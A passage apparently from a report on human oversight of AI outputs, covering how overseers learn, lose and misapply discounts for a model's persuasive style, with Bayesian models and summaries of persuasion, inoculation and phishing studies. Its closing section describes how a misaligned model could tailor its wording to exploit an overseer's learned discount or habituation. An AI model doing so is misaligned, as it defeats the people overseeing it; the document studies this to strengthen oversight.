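The stealth group's final conversation was about autumn, so the study did not directly test whether they had become resistant to persuasion. A direct test would have also given them an openly persuasive conversation at the end. If it had moved them less than it moved people who had used the unmodified chatbot, that would have suggested that eight weeks of hidden arguments had taught them some resistance.

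The people who did have the open conversation had already used an AI assistant regularly for twelve weeks, and the conversation still swayed them considerably. General familiarity with chatbots evidently did not make them immune. But their own assistant had not tried to persuade them, and the chatbot that did was new to them, so they had had no chance to learn its style.

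## Why learning the right discount depends on feedback

After a thousand reports, the procurement analyst may suspect that the model's style makes every supplier look better than it is, but still not know by how much. If a report makes a supplier seem worth 75 points out of 100, the supplier may be worth 75, or it may be worth 60 and described flatteringly. The analyst can settle this only by finding out how good some of the suppliers really are, not by reading more reports.

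### What reading alone cannot reveal

A simple model shows why:

apparent quality = true quality + b + noise

True quality is the score the analyst would give after a full check. Style inflation, b, is the number of points the model's style adds on average. Noise is everything else that makes a report seem better or worse than it is, such as a well-chosen example or the analyst's mood, and it averages to zero.

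An analyst who never checks the reports sees only the sum of true quality and inflation, plus noise. If the reports seem worth 75 points on average, the suppliers' true quality may average 75 with no inflation, 60 with an inflation of 15, or 50 with an inflation of 25. Averaging more reports reduces the noise and makes the figure of 75 more precise, but the analyst still cannot tell which explanation is right.

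Outside knowledge can sometimes replace a check. If the office knows from years of audits that its suppliers average about 60, the analyst can infer the inflation of 15 just by comparing averages. Knowing the answer in a single case also helps, as with the quiz question about Darwin's ship, but the analyst has little such knowledge about unfamiliar trades.

### How quickly checks teach

When the analyst checks a report fully, the difference between its apparent and true quality equals b plus noise. A single difference is a poor estimate of b, because a gap of 30 points could be mostly noise. The average over n checks is more reliable, since its standard deviation is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

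How far the analyst should trust this average depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the analyst's best guess is that the style has no effect, but they think it could plausibly raise or lower scores, with a standard deviation of τ. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, weights the evidence and the initial belief by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The evidence has a precision of n/σ² and the initial belief has a precision of 1/τ², which gives:

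estimate of b = average observed inflation × n / (n + σ²/τ²)

The initial belief therefore carries as much weight as σ²/τ² checks. If σ is 20 and τ is 10, that is four checks. If the true inflation b is 15 points, the analyst's estimate will average half of that, or 7.5 points, after four checks and 12 points after 16.

The table shows how the average estimate changes under other assumptions. The true inflation is 15 points throughout, and the analyst can do about forty checks in a month.

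| Situation | 4 checks | 16 checks | 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example (σ = 20, τ = 10) | 7.5 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Much steadier inflation (σ = 5) | 14.1 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Much noisier feedback (σ = 40) | 3.0 | 7.5 | 10.7 |
| Warning to expect 30 points (σ = 20, τ = 10) | 22.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

The analyst in the last row discounts too much at first because of an exaggerated warning about the model. Checks correct this mistake just as they correct excessive trust. Without checks, the estimate would stay at 30.

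The analyst fully checks one report in ten, so 16 checks take eight working days. An overseer who checks one output in twenty would need 320 outputs to complete 16 checks.

Learning to discount selectively takes longer, because the analyst has to learn how much a particular feature inflates a report. In the earlier example, 14% of reports had figures without a source. If the analyst checks reports at random, finding 16 of them takes about 114 checks, or nearly three months. An overseer who checks one output in twenty would need nearly six months, by which time an update to the model might have made the lesson outdated. The analyst could learn faster by choosing these reports to check, but only after suspecting that the feature matters.

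Many overseers also have to rely on evidence less informative than a full check, such as whether a supplier they approved later delivered on time. Delivery depends partly on luck as well as on the supplier's quality, so each outcome reveals less about the report. In the third row of the table, where the noise is doubled, overseers learn only as much from 16 outcomes as from four full checks.

### When overseers choose what to check

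The formula assumes that the checked reports are a fair sample. Overseers often check only the reports that look suspicious, or learn outcomes only for the reports they accepted. Either habit can make the estimate badly wrong, however many reports they check.

Suppose the suppliers' true quality averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 15. If the reports inflate quality by 15 points and add noise with a standard deviation of 20, apparent quality averages 65 with a standard deviation of 25. The analyst accepts the better-looking half. These reports look good partly because the suppliers are good and partly because of the noise, which on average adds about 13 points to the accepted reports and subtracts about 13 from the rejected ones.

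An analyst who checks only accepted reports will therefore see an average inflation of about 28 points, while one who checks only rejected reports will see about 2 and conclude that the style is almost harmless. The average across all reports is 15. Accepted reports do overstate their suppliers by about 28 points on average, but an analyst who subtracts 28 from every new report will reject many good ones.

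Selective checking also hides one kind of mistake. In the first month of the earlier example, the analyst approved 90% of correct claims and 60% of incorrect ones. At those rates, if 40 of 400 reports are faulty, the analyst approves 24 faulty reports and rejects 36 sound ones. Someone who checks only the rejected reports will never find the 24 faulty ones that persuaded the analyst. Checking only the approved reports will uncover some of those 24, but none of the 36 sound reports rejected by mistake.

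This second habit can make excessive suspicion hard to unlearn. An analyst who rejects nearly everything learns little about the rejected suppliers, because the office never buys from them. The few approvals that turn out badly seem to confirm the suspicion. The office would avoid both problems if it checked a random sample that includes rejected reports, or slipped in test cases with known answers.

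### Confident advisers with and without a record

A source's style can also affect how often people check it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with fictional advisers who differed in confidence and accuracy. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs, then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Participants believed the advisers had seen full-body pictures. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones about 30%. Accurate advisers were right about each of the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones were always wrong by roughly 20 to 40 pounds, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

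In the second of two experiments, 377 people judged five photographs. After each photograph, some learned how far off the adviser had been, some did not, and some could buy this information. The table shows how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident | Hesitant | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
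| Free | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| None | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With free feedback, advisers' accuracy made a large difference and their confidence had no significant effect. Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed the confident ones. Jones and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since an AI adviser's wrong answers did not reliably reduce its influence when nobody told participants about them.

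When feedback was for sale, each piece cost one lottery ticket, and a participant could win at most two tickets per photograph. Participants bought feedback 22% of the time. On average, they bought it 1.58 times out of five for hesitant advisers and 0.63 times for confident ones. At those rates, an overseer would complete 16 checks after about 51 outputs from a hesitant source and about 127 from a confident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often people bought feedback.

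Participants who bought feedback followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones (91% against 50%), and the adviser's confidence did not affect them. Those who bought none followed confident advisers much more than hesitant ones (83% against 42%). Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may already have been more careful. Even so, a model that writes with uniform confidence could discourage overseers from making the checks that would reveal its errors.

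People still discounted imperfectly after feedback. In the first experiment, 184 people received free feedback on five photographs and then judged five more without it. All the advice on these later photographs was correct. Participants moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been accurate before, and 54% of the way towards those who had been wrong every time. They carried their distrust over to good advice, which was reasonable because they couldn't have known that the advisers had improved. Advisers who had made five errors in a row still had a surprising amount of influence, perhaps because participants thought that someone who had seen the whole body knew more than they did.

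The inaccurate advisers had no consistent bias to subtract, because they erred in both directions. Participants could only give their advice less weight.

### Learning what one speaker means by "probably"

People quickly learn to interpret a source that uses words consistently if they can see the truth each time. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed online participants short videos about a machine that dispensed blue and orange gumballs. In each video, an adult told a child, who could not see into the machine, how likely she was to get the colour she wanted. Participants could see the gumballs, so they could compare the adult's words with the actual proportion of that colour.

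In the videos, a cautious speaker said "might" when 60% of the gumballs were the right colour and "probably" when 90% were. A confident speaker said "probably" at 60% and "might" at 25%. After 20 videos, participants expected the cautious speaker to use "might" for a wider range of chances and the confident speaker to do the same with "probably". The difference remained in a 25-video version where both speakers used the two words equally often, so participants had learned more than which word each speaker preferred.

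In a final experiment, 80 people watched the same 25 videos. They then heard the speaker without seeing a machine, and distributed ten coins among nine possible machines to show which one they thought the speaker was looking at. Those who had learned from the cautious speaker inferred a higher chance from both "might" and "probably" than the others did. They had adjusted how they interpreted the words, as an overseer should after learning that a model's "clearly" often accompanies weak evidence.

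This was an easy case because each speaker used each word for only one proportion, so there was almost no noise. In the style model, if σ were 2 and τ were 10, one check would move the estimate 96% of the way to the observed inflation. The speakers also weren't trying to persuade anyone, and participants saw the true proportion in every video.

Each participant had also met only one speaker, so they might have adapted to the situation rather than to the speaker. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports an experiment in which listeners formed separate expectations for different speakers. An analyst who works with two models may therefore be able to learn a separate correction for each.

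### Correcting for a predictable bias in financial markets

Stock analysts' earnings forecasts provide evidence over years rather than minutes. Companies announce their actual earnings every quarter, so investors learn how far off each forecast was, whether or not they acted on it.

Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, give an example of what investors can do with this information. One forecaster always predicts earnings three cents too low. Another is two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. The second is closer to the truth, but the first is more useful, because an investor who knows the pattern can add three cents and get the exact figure. In the style model, the first forecaster's error is all bias, which people can learn to remove through feedback, while the second's is all noise, which they can't.

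The same reasoning applies to AI reports. An overseer who gets good feedback could work more safely with a model that overrates every supplier by 15 points than with one that overrates some by 30 and others not at all. Without feedback, the overseer cannot learn how much to subtract, so the consistency doesn't help.

Hilary and Hsu used quarterly forecasts from 1994 to 2006 to test whether investors prefer consistency. They included only forecasters with at least eight quarters of experience. For each forecaster and company, they measured how strongly the share price moved when the forecaster revised a prediction. They ranked the forecasters covering each company by how consistent their errors were and by how small those errors were.

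Consistency and accuracy were both associated with more influence over prices, but consistency mattered more. Its coefficient was 8.71, compared with 1.97 for accuracy, and the two can be compared because the rankings had a similar spread. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency raised the price reaction by about half the median reaction. Consistency mattered more for companies with many institutional investors, such as pension funds, while accuracy mattered more for companies with fewer. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found a similar pattern in forecasts by companies' own managers, where more sophisticated investors and experienced analysts were better at recognising the value of consistency.

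These results concern prices, which combine the decisions of many traders, so they do not show how any one person learned. Consistent forecasters may also have had better information. Hilary and Hsu argue that some deliberately predicted low earnings to give managers easy targets to beat, and got better access to the company in return. The study controlled for differences such as experience, but some of these forecasters' influence may still have come from this access rather than from investors correcting a known bias.

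Research on stock recommendations shows more directly who makes the correction. Brokers' recommendations tend to be too favourable, partly because buy recommendations bring in more business than sell recommendations. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), an early version of their study, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found that fewer than 5% of 121,130 recommendations made between 1993 and 2002 were to sell. They also separated trades below $20,000 from those above $50,000, because individuals usually make small trades and institutions usually make large ones.

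The published version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, describes how the two groups responded:

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

Large traders treated each recommendation as roughly one step less favourable than its wording. They discounted it further if the broker belonged to a bank that had helped the company issue shares, which gave the broker another reason to be positive. Small traders took the words literally in both cases. In the early version, portfolios that followed the recommendations literally did worse than the market.

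Malmendier and Shanthikumar think that institutions learn about the bias more easily because they make such decisions repeatedly, specialise and get feedback more often. But institutions also employ people with more financial training, and institutions that invest badly lose clients, so the study cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

Small traders could also have detected the bias without following share prices. When fewer than one recommendation in twenty is to sell, "buy" can hardly mean that a share is unusually good. The analyst could make the same inference from averages if the model called nearly every supplier excellent. The small traders' failure to make it suggests that people do not reliably notice inflated ratings even when the evidence is easy to see.

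### Learning the bias instead of the discount

Without feedback, repeated exposure can make people share a source's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people in a preliminary group chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI model trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, choosing "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

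Another 50 people then each did the task alone 150 times, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the AI's also rose, from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

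The researchers repeated the experiment with other people's answers in place of the AI's, and with false labels, using 50 participants for each version. The table shows how often participants chose "more sad" before seeing the other answer.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
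| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the change. The AI's answers were more biased than people's, and Glickman and Sharot suggest that they were also less noisy, which would make the bias easier to learn. This consistency may have helped people adopt the AI's bias, even though consistency helped investors correct a forecaster's bias.

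In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points on average. Fifty people who worked only with this algorithm over five blocks came to overestimate by about 5 points more than they had alone, and the error grew by about a point per block. They always gave their own answer first, so they could not have been copying the algorithm's. Another 50 people worked with an algorithm that was always right, and their average error fell by 3.6 points. People evidently moved towards the algorithm's estimates whether or not those estimates were accurate.

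They were also poor at noticing this. In one version, 120 people worked with several algorithms in turn. These participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same.

In a further experiment, people were affected by just seeing an AI's output, without interacting with the AI. They chose which of six faces most probably belonged to a financial manager, before and after looking at images. Fifty of them saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. This group chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. Another 50 people saw abstract patterns, and how often they chose white men did not change significantly.

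Extending the style model helps explain how people can learn a bias from a source they might instead have learned to correct. Suppose the analyst scores each supplier before reading the AI's report, and the reports are on average 15 points more favourable. The gap could mean that the AI is too generous or that the analyst is too harsh. If the analyst thinks both errors are equally plausible, they should attribute half the gap to each. If they think their own bias could be twice as large as the AI's (a standard deviation of 20 points against 10), they should attribute only 3 of the 15 points to the AI and raise their own scores by 12.

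Reading more reports would not correct this division, because each one shows only the gap between the analyst's opinion and the model's. Glickman and Sharot make the related point that adopting an AI's bias can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. As the analyst's opinions move towards the model's, the gap shrinks, so the most obvious sign that something is wrong becomes harder to see.

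The people who learned to correct a source could compare it with the truth. Those who watched the gumball videos could see the true proportion each time, and investors saw the announced earnings. Glickman and Sharot describe no such feedback in their trials. Their participants also saw the 12 faces for only half a second, which left them unsure of their own judgment. The researchers had told them only that the algorithm had been trained for the task, so they had no reason to suspect a bias, whereas investors knew that brokers profit from optimism.

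The studies also differ in too many other ways to show that feedback alone explains the contrast. Glickman and Sharot's main experiments did not compare people who learned the right answers with people who did not. Their AI gave answers without arguments, so the results do not show whether a persuasive argument would speed up the drift or make people suspicious enough to stop it. The analyst has more time than the participants did and can consult accounts and contracts, but checks them for only one report in ten. For the other nine, the model's view of a supplier may be the only one the analyst has for comparison.

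## How learned resistance fades

An analyst who has learned how far to discount a model's reports can lose that protection in three ways. The analyst may remember a claim but forget the reason for doubting it, lose the skill of spotting weak passages by not practicing it, or keep the skill but stop using it because months have passed without a bad report. The evidence comes from classroom experiments on persuasion, from training against misinformation and phishing, and from people who supervise coding agents.

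### Remembering the claim but not the source

During the Second World War, researchers measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after the soldiers watched an army propaganda film. The film seemed to have changed opinions more after nine weeks. The researchers called this the sleeper effect, a rise in a message's influence over time as the reason for discounting it weakens. They suspected that the soldiers had distrusted the film at first and later forgotten where its arguments came from.

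In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this idea with history students at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four articles on current issues, with the source named at the end of each. The same article on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

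The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Net opinion change is the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which it moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
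| Net opinion change, after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, immediately | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

The students learned and forgot the facts at about the same rate whoever the source was. At first they resisted the conclusions of sources they distrusted, but after four weeks this resistance had disappeared.

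Hovland and Weiss concluded that resistance fades when people stop connecting the content with its source, even if they still remember the source. A student asked about submarines, for example, would think of the arguments without thinking of *Pravda*. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source to begin with, 93% could name it immediately after reading and 55% could still do so four weeks later. The students' ratings of the sources' trustworthiness had not changed significantly.

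This matters more for claims the analyst remembers than for a report the analyst is reading. A new report has the model's familiar layout and phrasing, which should remind the analyst of the reasons for caution. But suppose the analyst reads in March that a haulage firm has lost two large customers, and gives this little weight because the report cites no source. When a colleague asks about the firm in May, the analyst may remember the lost customers but not that the only evidence was one unsupported sentence.

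The experiment was small, and every student read the articles in class because a lecturer asked them to. It also had no group that read the articles without a named source, so it can't show how much of the initial difference came from distrust of one source and how much from respect for the other.

### Why late corrections may fade fastest

Later researchers often failed to find the sleeper effect, and some doubted that it existed. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets, mostly from American university students. The first delayed test came an average of 18 days after people read the message. When people had a reason to discount a message, its influence rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.13), but the opinions of people who had received no message moved by the same amount. The influence of messages from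 credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. On average, the gap in influence between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because the trusted ones lost influence.

A discounted message did gain influence, by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about what they read. Kumkale and Albarracín used three signs of such careful reading. When the reason for distrust came after the message, influence rose by 0.24 if people had received the message more than once, 0.26 if the issue mattered to them and 0.25 if they already knew a lot about it. When the reason came first, the corresponding changes were −0.06, −0.06 and 0.02, none significant.

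People also had to discount the message heavily at first. Its influence grew most when the reason for distrust had initially cancelled almost all of its effect. When the message had persuaded people despite that reason, its influence tended to fade, as it does with most messages.

These findings are somewhat uncertain because the median group receiving a discounted message had only 27 people. The three signs of careful reading also often occurred in the same experiments, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. There is even less evidence about memory. Only 11 data sets recorded whether people remembered the reason for distrust, and the message's influence grew more in those where fewer people did.

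Readers are safer when they learn the reason for caution before the message, as when an analyst knows from the first line that a model wrote the report. Learning it afterwards is riskier, as when an auditor warns a week later that a report was unreliable. The most conscientious readers may then be the most exposed, because they have thought about the arguments and remember them. In research on sponsorship disclosures, late disclosures lowered credibility far more than early ones, but the sleeper effect suggests that this strong reaction may also be the first to fade.

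Irritation with a message can fade in a similar way. Kronrod and Huber (2019), in *Ad wearout wearout*, found that the harm frequent repetition does to people's preference for a brand can reverse over time. Perhaps the annoyance passes while the familiarity remains. If the same is true of AI reports, an analyst returning from a long holiday could find the model's style less tiresome and its claims more familiar.

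### A model of two fading effects

Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) explained the role of order by treating the message and the reason for distrust as two communications with opposite effects on opinion. The sleeper effect occurs if the two are about equally strong at first and the reason for distrust fades faster. The reason for distrust has to come after the message because information that people receive first tends to last longer.

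A simple equation expresses the idea:

P(t) = A·exp(−at) − D·exp(−dt)

P(t) is the message's net influence after t weeks. A is the influence it would have had at the start without the discount, and D is the initial size of the discount. The message's influence fades at rate a and the discount at rate d. The table uses invented values of A = 10, D = 8, a = 0.05 and d = 0.3, so the message loses about 5% of its remaining strength each week and the discount about 26%.

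| Weeks since reading | Message | Discount | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| 26 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| 43 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The net influence triples in about six weeks and then declines, because by then almost no discount remains and the message itself is fading.

Influence rises only if the discount initially shrinks by more per week (dD) than the message does (aA). Here dD is 2.4 and aA is 0.5. If the analyst had discounted the message by only 1 point instead of 8, dD would be 0.3 and influence would fall from the start. This matches Kumkale and Albarracín's finding that the initial discount must be strong. Influence would also not rise if the discount faded no faster than the message, which is roughly what happened when people knew the reason for distrust in advance.

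Hovland and Weiss's results fit an extreme version of the idea that the discount people apply to an untrusted source fades faster than the message's effect. If we take the trusted source's effect as a measure of the undiscounted message, it fell by almost half in four weeks, from 23.0% to 12.3%. The discount, measured as the gap between the trusted and untrusted sources, fell from 16.4 points to slightly below zero.

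The equation also shows how little a strong but short-lived discount may achieve. The net influence summed over all future weeks is A/a − D/d, or about 173, compared with 200 without any discount. The analyst's discount removes 80% of the message's influence on the day of reading but only about 13% of its influence over time. The 80% figure is the relevant one for the decision to approve today's report, but the 13% figure is closer to the discount's effect on the general picture of suppliers that the analyst builds up over the year, unless something reminds the analyst of the reason for doubt.

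Real memory is less orderly than two smooth curves, and the equation treats each message separately. One early and one late measurement are also not enough to test the equation. Someone who measured the influence in the table at the start and again after 43 weeks would find 2.0 and 1.2, and would miss the peak.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, has this limitation. The AI's effect on political views shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 within five to ten months. Among the same 2,782 participants, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

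The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did (14% compared with 5%). The researchers had thought it might keep less, because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to evaluate the claims, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

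If the AI's effect on opinions faded at a steady rate over the median gap of ten months, a would be about 0.045 per week, close to the value in the example. But the study does not test how fast the discount fades, which is the other half of the equation. It was not designed to give participants a strong reason to distrust the arguments afterwards, so there may have been little discount to fade. It also measured opinions only twice, so the AI's influence could have risen for some people before it fell. A proper test would wait until after the conversation to warn a random half of the participants that the AI had been unreliable, and would question different groups after one, six and twenty weeks.

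The decline suggests that a single persuasive report would have little lasting effect on the analyst's opinion of a supplier. But an overseer usually sees a claim more than once. The participants had one conversation about the issue and then none for months, while the analyst reads twenty new reports the next day, some of which may repeat the same assumptions about the trade.

### How quickly trained resistance is lost

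Overseers who have learned to resist an AI's rhetoric can also lose that resistance. The closest evidence comes from research on psychological inoculation, which warns people about misleading arguments and shows them weakened examples so that they can resist full-strength versions later. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how long this resistance lasts.

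The first experiment used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing warming. Among those who saw only the petition, the average estimate fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who first read a text explaining how the petition misled people, it rose from 85% to 92%.

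The second experiment used *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread invented misinformation and learn six common techniques, such as conspiracy thinking and deliberate polarisation. Players then rated how reliable misleading posts seemed. The table gives the protective effect in standard deviations, relative to people with no training.

| Time since training | Text, read once | Text, repeated after about 8 days | Game, played once |
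|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 | Not measured | 0.78 |
| 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | Not measured | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | 0.48 | Not significant |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days but only about a quarter of the remainder in the next three weeks, so the rate of loss was not constant. An overseer's training may similarly lose much of its effect in the first week and then level off, in which case a test at the end of the course would greatly overstate how much of the effect lasts.

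Reading the text twice seemed to help, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. After 29 days, people who had read it twice were clearly better protected than people with no training, but not significantly better protected than those who had read it once (p = .085). A second session of the game gave no detectable protection at 29 days. The other three experiments tested videos about emotional manipulation, which could remain effective for a month. Maertens and colleagues concluded that boosters work if they strengthen memory.

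The first experiment also suggests that people come to remember less about how to protect themselves from misinformation, even though they still want to. Reading the text a second time greatly improved memory of its content at 29 days (by 0.74 standard deviations) but did not change motivation to resist misinformation. An overseer could therefore get worse at catching the model's errors while remaining keen to catch them, and asking whether they feel vigilant would not reveal the problem.

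Practice may preserve a skill without any formal refresher. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study by Maertens and others in which the benefit of a 15-minute game disappeared within two months, but lasted for three months when participants took repeated tests. The tests presumably made people recall and use what they had learned. The analyst's two full checks a day may provide similar practice, which someone who only reads and approves doesn't get.

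All these results describe resistance to misleading material. By themselves, they don't show whether people remained equally willing to believe accurate material, so some of what faded may have been general suspicion rather than skill at telling the two apart.

### What phishing exercises show about training at work

Inoculation experiments have two advantages over workplaces, since they pay people to complete the training and test them soon afterwards. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. About once a month, the organisation sent everyone a fake phishing email, modelled on messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Employees who clicked on the link saw either one of four kinds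 of training or, in the control group, an ordinary error page.

Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered much more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of employees and others around 30%. Without a control group, researchers could have mistaken a run of easy emails for successful training, or a run of difficult ones for forgetting. An office that tracked how many faulty reports its overseers missed each month would have the same problem if the model and the suppliers changed over that time.

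Employees also had to take a general security course once a year. If its lessons faded gradually, those who had just taken it should have done better than those who had taken it eleven months earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between the time since the course and how likely employees were to click. The lessons may have faded within days, or the course may never have changed behaviour. Earlier studies that they review found that security quiz scores improved at first, but the gains disappeared after four to five months in some cases and after one month in another. These studies mostly tested knowledge, though, and people who know the signs of a phishing email can still miss them when they are busy.

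The exercises gave people little chance to learn. In a typical round, only about 10% of employees clicked and so received any training. At that rate, the average employee would get less than one lesson in eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of people formally completed them. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Employees who completed more static-page sessions tended to fail more often.

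Ho and colleagues describe another study, in which an email warning employees of consequences for failing future exercises worked as well as training. This suggests that employees already knew much of what the training taught and mainly needed a reminder to apply it. If overseers are similar, they may lose the habit of thinking about the model's tactics while reading before they forget what those tactics are.

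### Relaxing after a run of good results

An overseer who remembers everything can still become less suspicious because the model has been doing well, and this is partly reasonable. Suppose an update makes the model more reliable, and the analyst starts from the old record of one faulty report in ten, weighted as 20 checks. After n full checks without an error, the analyst's estimate of the share of faulty reports is 2/(20 + n). Forty clean checks, a month's work, lower it from 10% to 3.3%.

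The analyst has also read 360 other reports that month and heard no complaints about them. This is weak evidence that they were clean, because nobody has checked them and some errors take months to surface. Counting all 400 as clean would therefore give an unreliable estimate of 2/420, or 0.5%.

The estimate affects how suspicious the analyst should be when judging a report only by reading it. Suppose approving a faulty report does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, and d′ is 1.0. The standard rule for setting the criterion then gives these results.

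| Basis for the estimate | Estimated share faulty | Best c | Sound reports approved | Faulty reports approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 10% | 0.0 | 69% | 31% |
| 40 clean checks | 3.3% | −1.2 | 95% | 75% |
| 400 reports counted as clean | 0.5% | −3.1 | More than 99.9% | 99.6% |

Sensitivity is the same in every row, so the analyst has lost no skill. Even with the well-founded estimate, the analyst approves three quarters of the faulty reports, which is acceptable only while such reports remain rare. With the unfounded estimate, reading the reports is almost pointless.

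The two estimates also change by different amounts when an error is found. If the next full check finds one, the careful analyst's estimate rises to 4.9%, and the share of faulty reports approved falls from 75% to 60%. The other analyst, who counted 400 reports as clean because no errors had surfaced, raises the estimate only to 0.7% and still approves about 99% of faulty reports.

People may also relax without changing their beliefs. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, such as a security warning that appears many times a day and almost never matters. Ho and colleagues mention that phishing exercises may cause fatigue from too many warnings or reminders. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, described earlier, refusals were much rarer after fifty or more requests. The testers may have become habituated, grown tired or decided that the agent was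 safe, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. But fifty harmless requests are weak evidence that the next one is harmless, so a justified change of belief probably does not explain the whole drop.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers of AI-written code who approved more and commented less over a longer period, seven months, had relaxed or had lost their skill at catching errors. To find out, researchers would have to plant known errors throughout the period. If reviewers caught fewer errors over time but did as well as ever after a reminder that errors were present, they would have relaxed, but if the reminder did not help, they would probably have lost the skill.

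### When automatic approval leaves room for oversight

Approval rates are a poor measure of this kind of relaxation. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt the agent more often. They may have shifted their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole. Users also reject plans more readily than single actions, which fits this explanation.

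Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One programmer reviews each request by hand and catches dangerous ones at the 5% rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session, stopping an average of 0.5 of the ten. Another approves everything automatically but reads the plan carefully and checks the work from time to time. If the second programmer stops three of the ten, their oversight is six times as effective, even though they review no requests by hand.

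The advantage depends on those three catches, which are invented. Experienced users may also interrupt more often because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. A refusal stops a command before it runs, while an interruption may come afterwards. The delay matters little if the agent has edited a file that the programmer can restore, but a great deal if it has deleted the only copy of a database. To tell whether experienced users oversee the agent better, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions they stop in time, which neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures.

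## How a learned discount can be exploited

An overseer who faithfully applies a learned discount may still misjudge a model's output if the output has changed since the discount was learned. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might deliberately adjust its wording to the overseer's predicted reaction. Training can also change the output without any deliberate choice by the model, because it makes the model produce more of whatever raters approved before.

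### When the style changes

In the earlier model of style inflation, the analyst did 16 full checks and learned, on average, to subtract 12 points from reports that made suppliers seem 15 points better than they were. If an update reduces the inflation to 3 points but the analyst still subtracts 12, every supplier will score 9 points too low.

An analyst could also make the opposite mistake. The update might replace the confident prose with plain, cautious wording but still make suppliers seem 15 points better, for example by leaving out bad news. An analyst who associates inflation with confident prose may then subtract nothing.

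The table follows the earlier example, in which the analyst approves any report above 65 points. Without inflation, sound reports average 70 and faulty ones 60.

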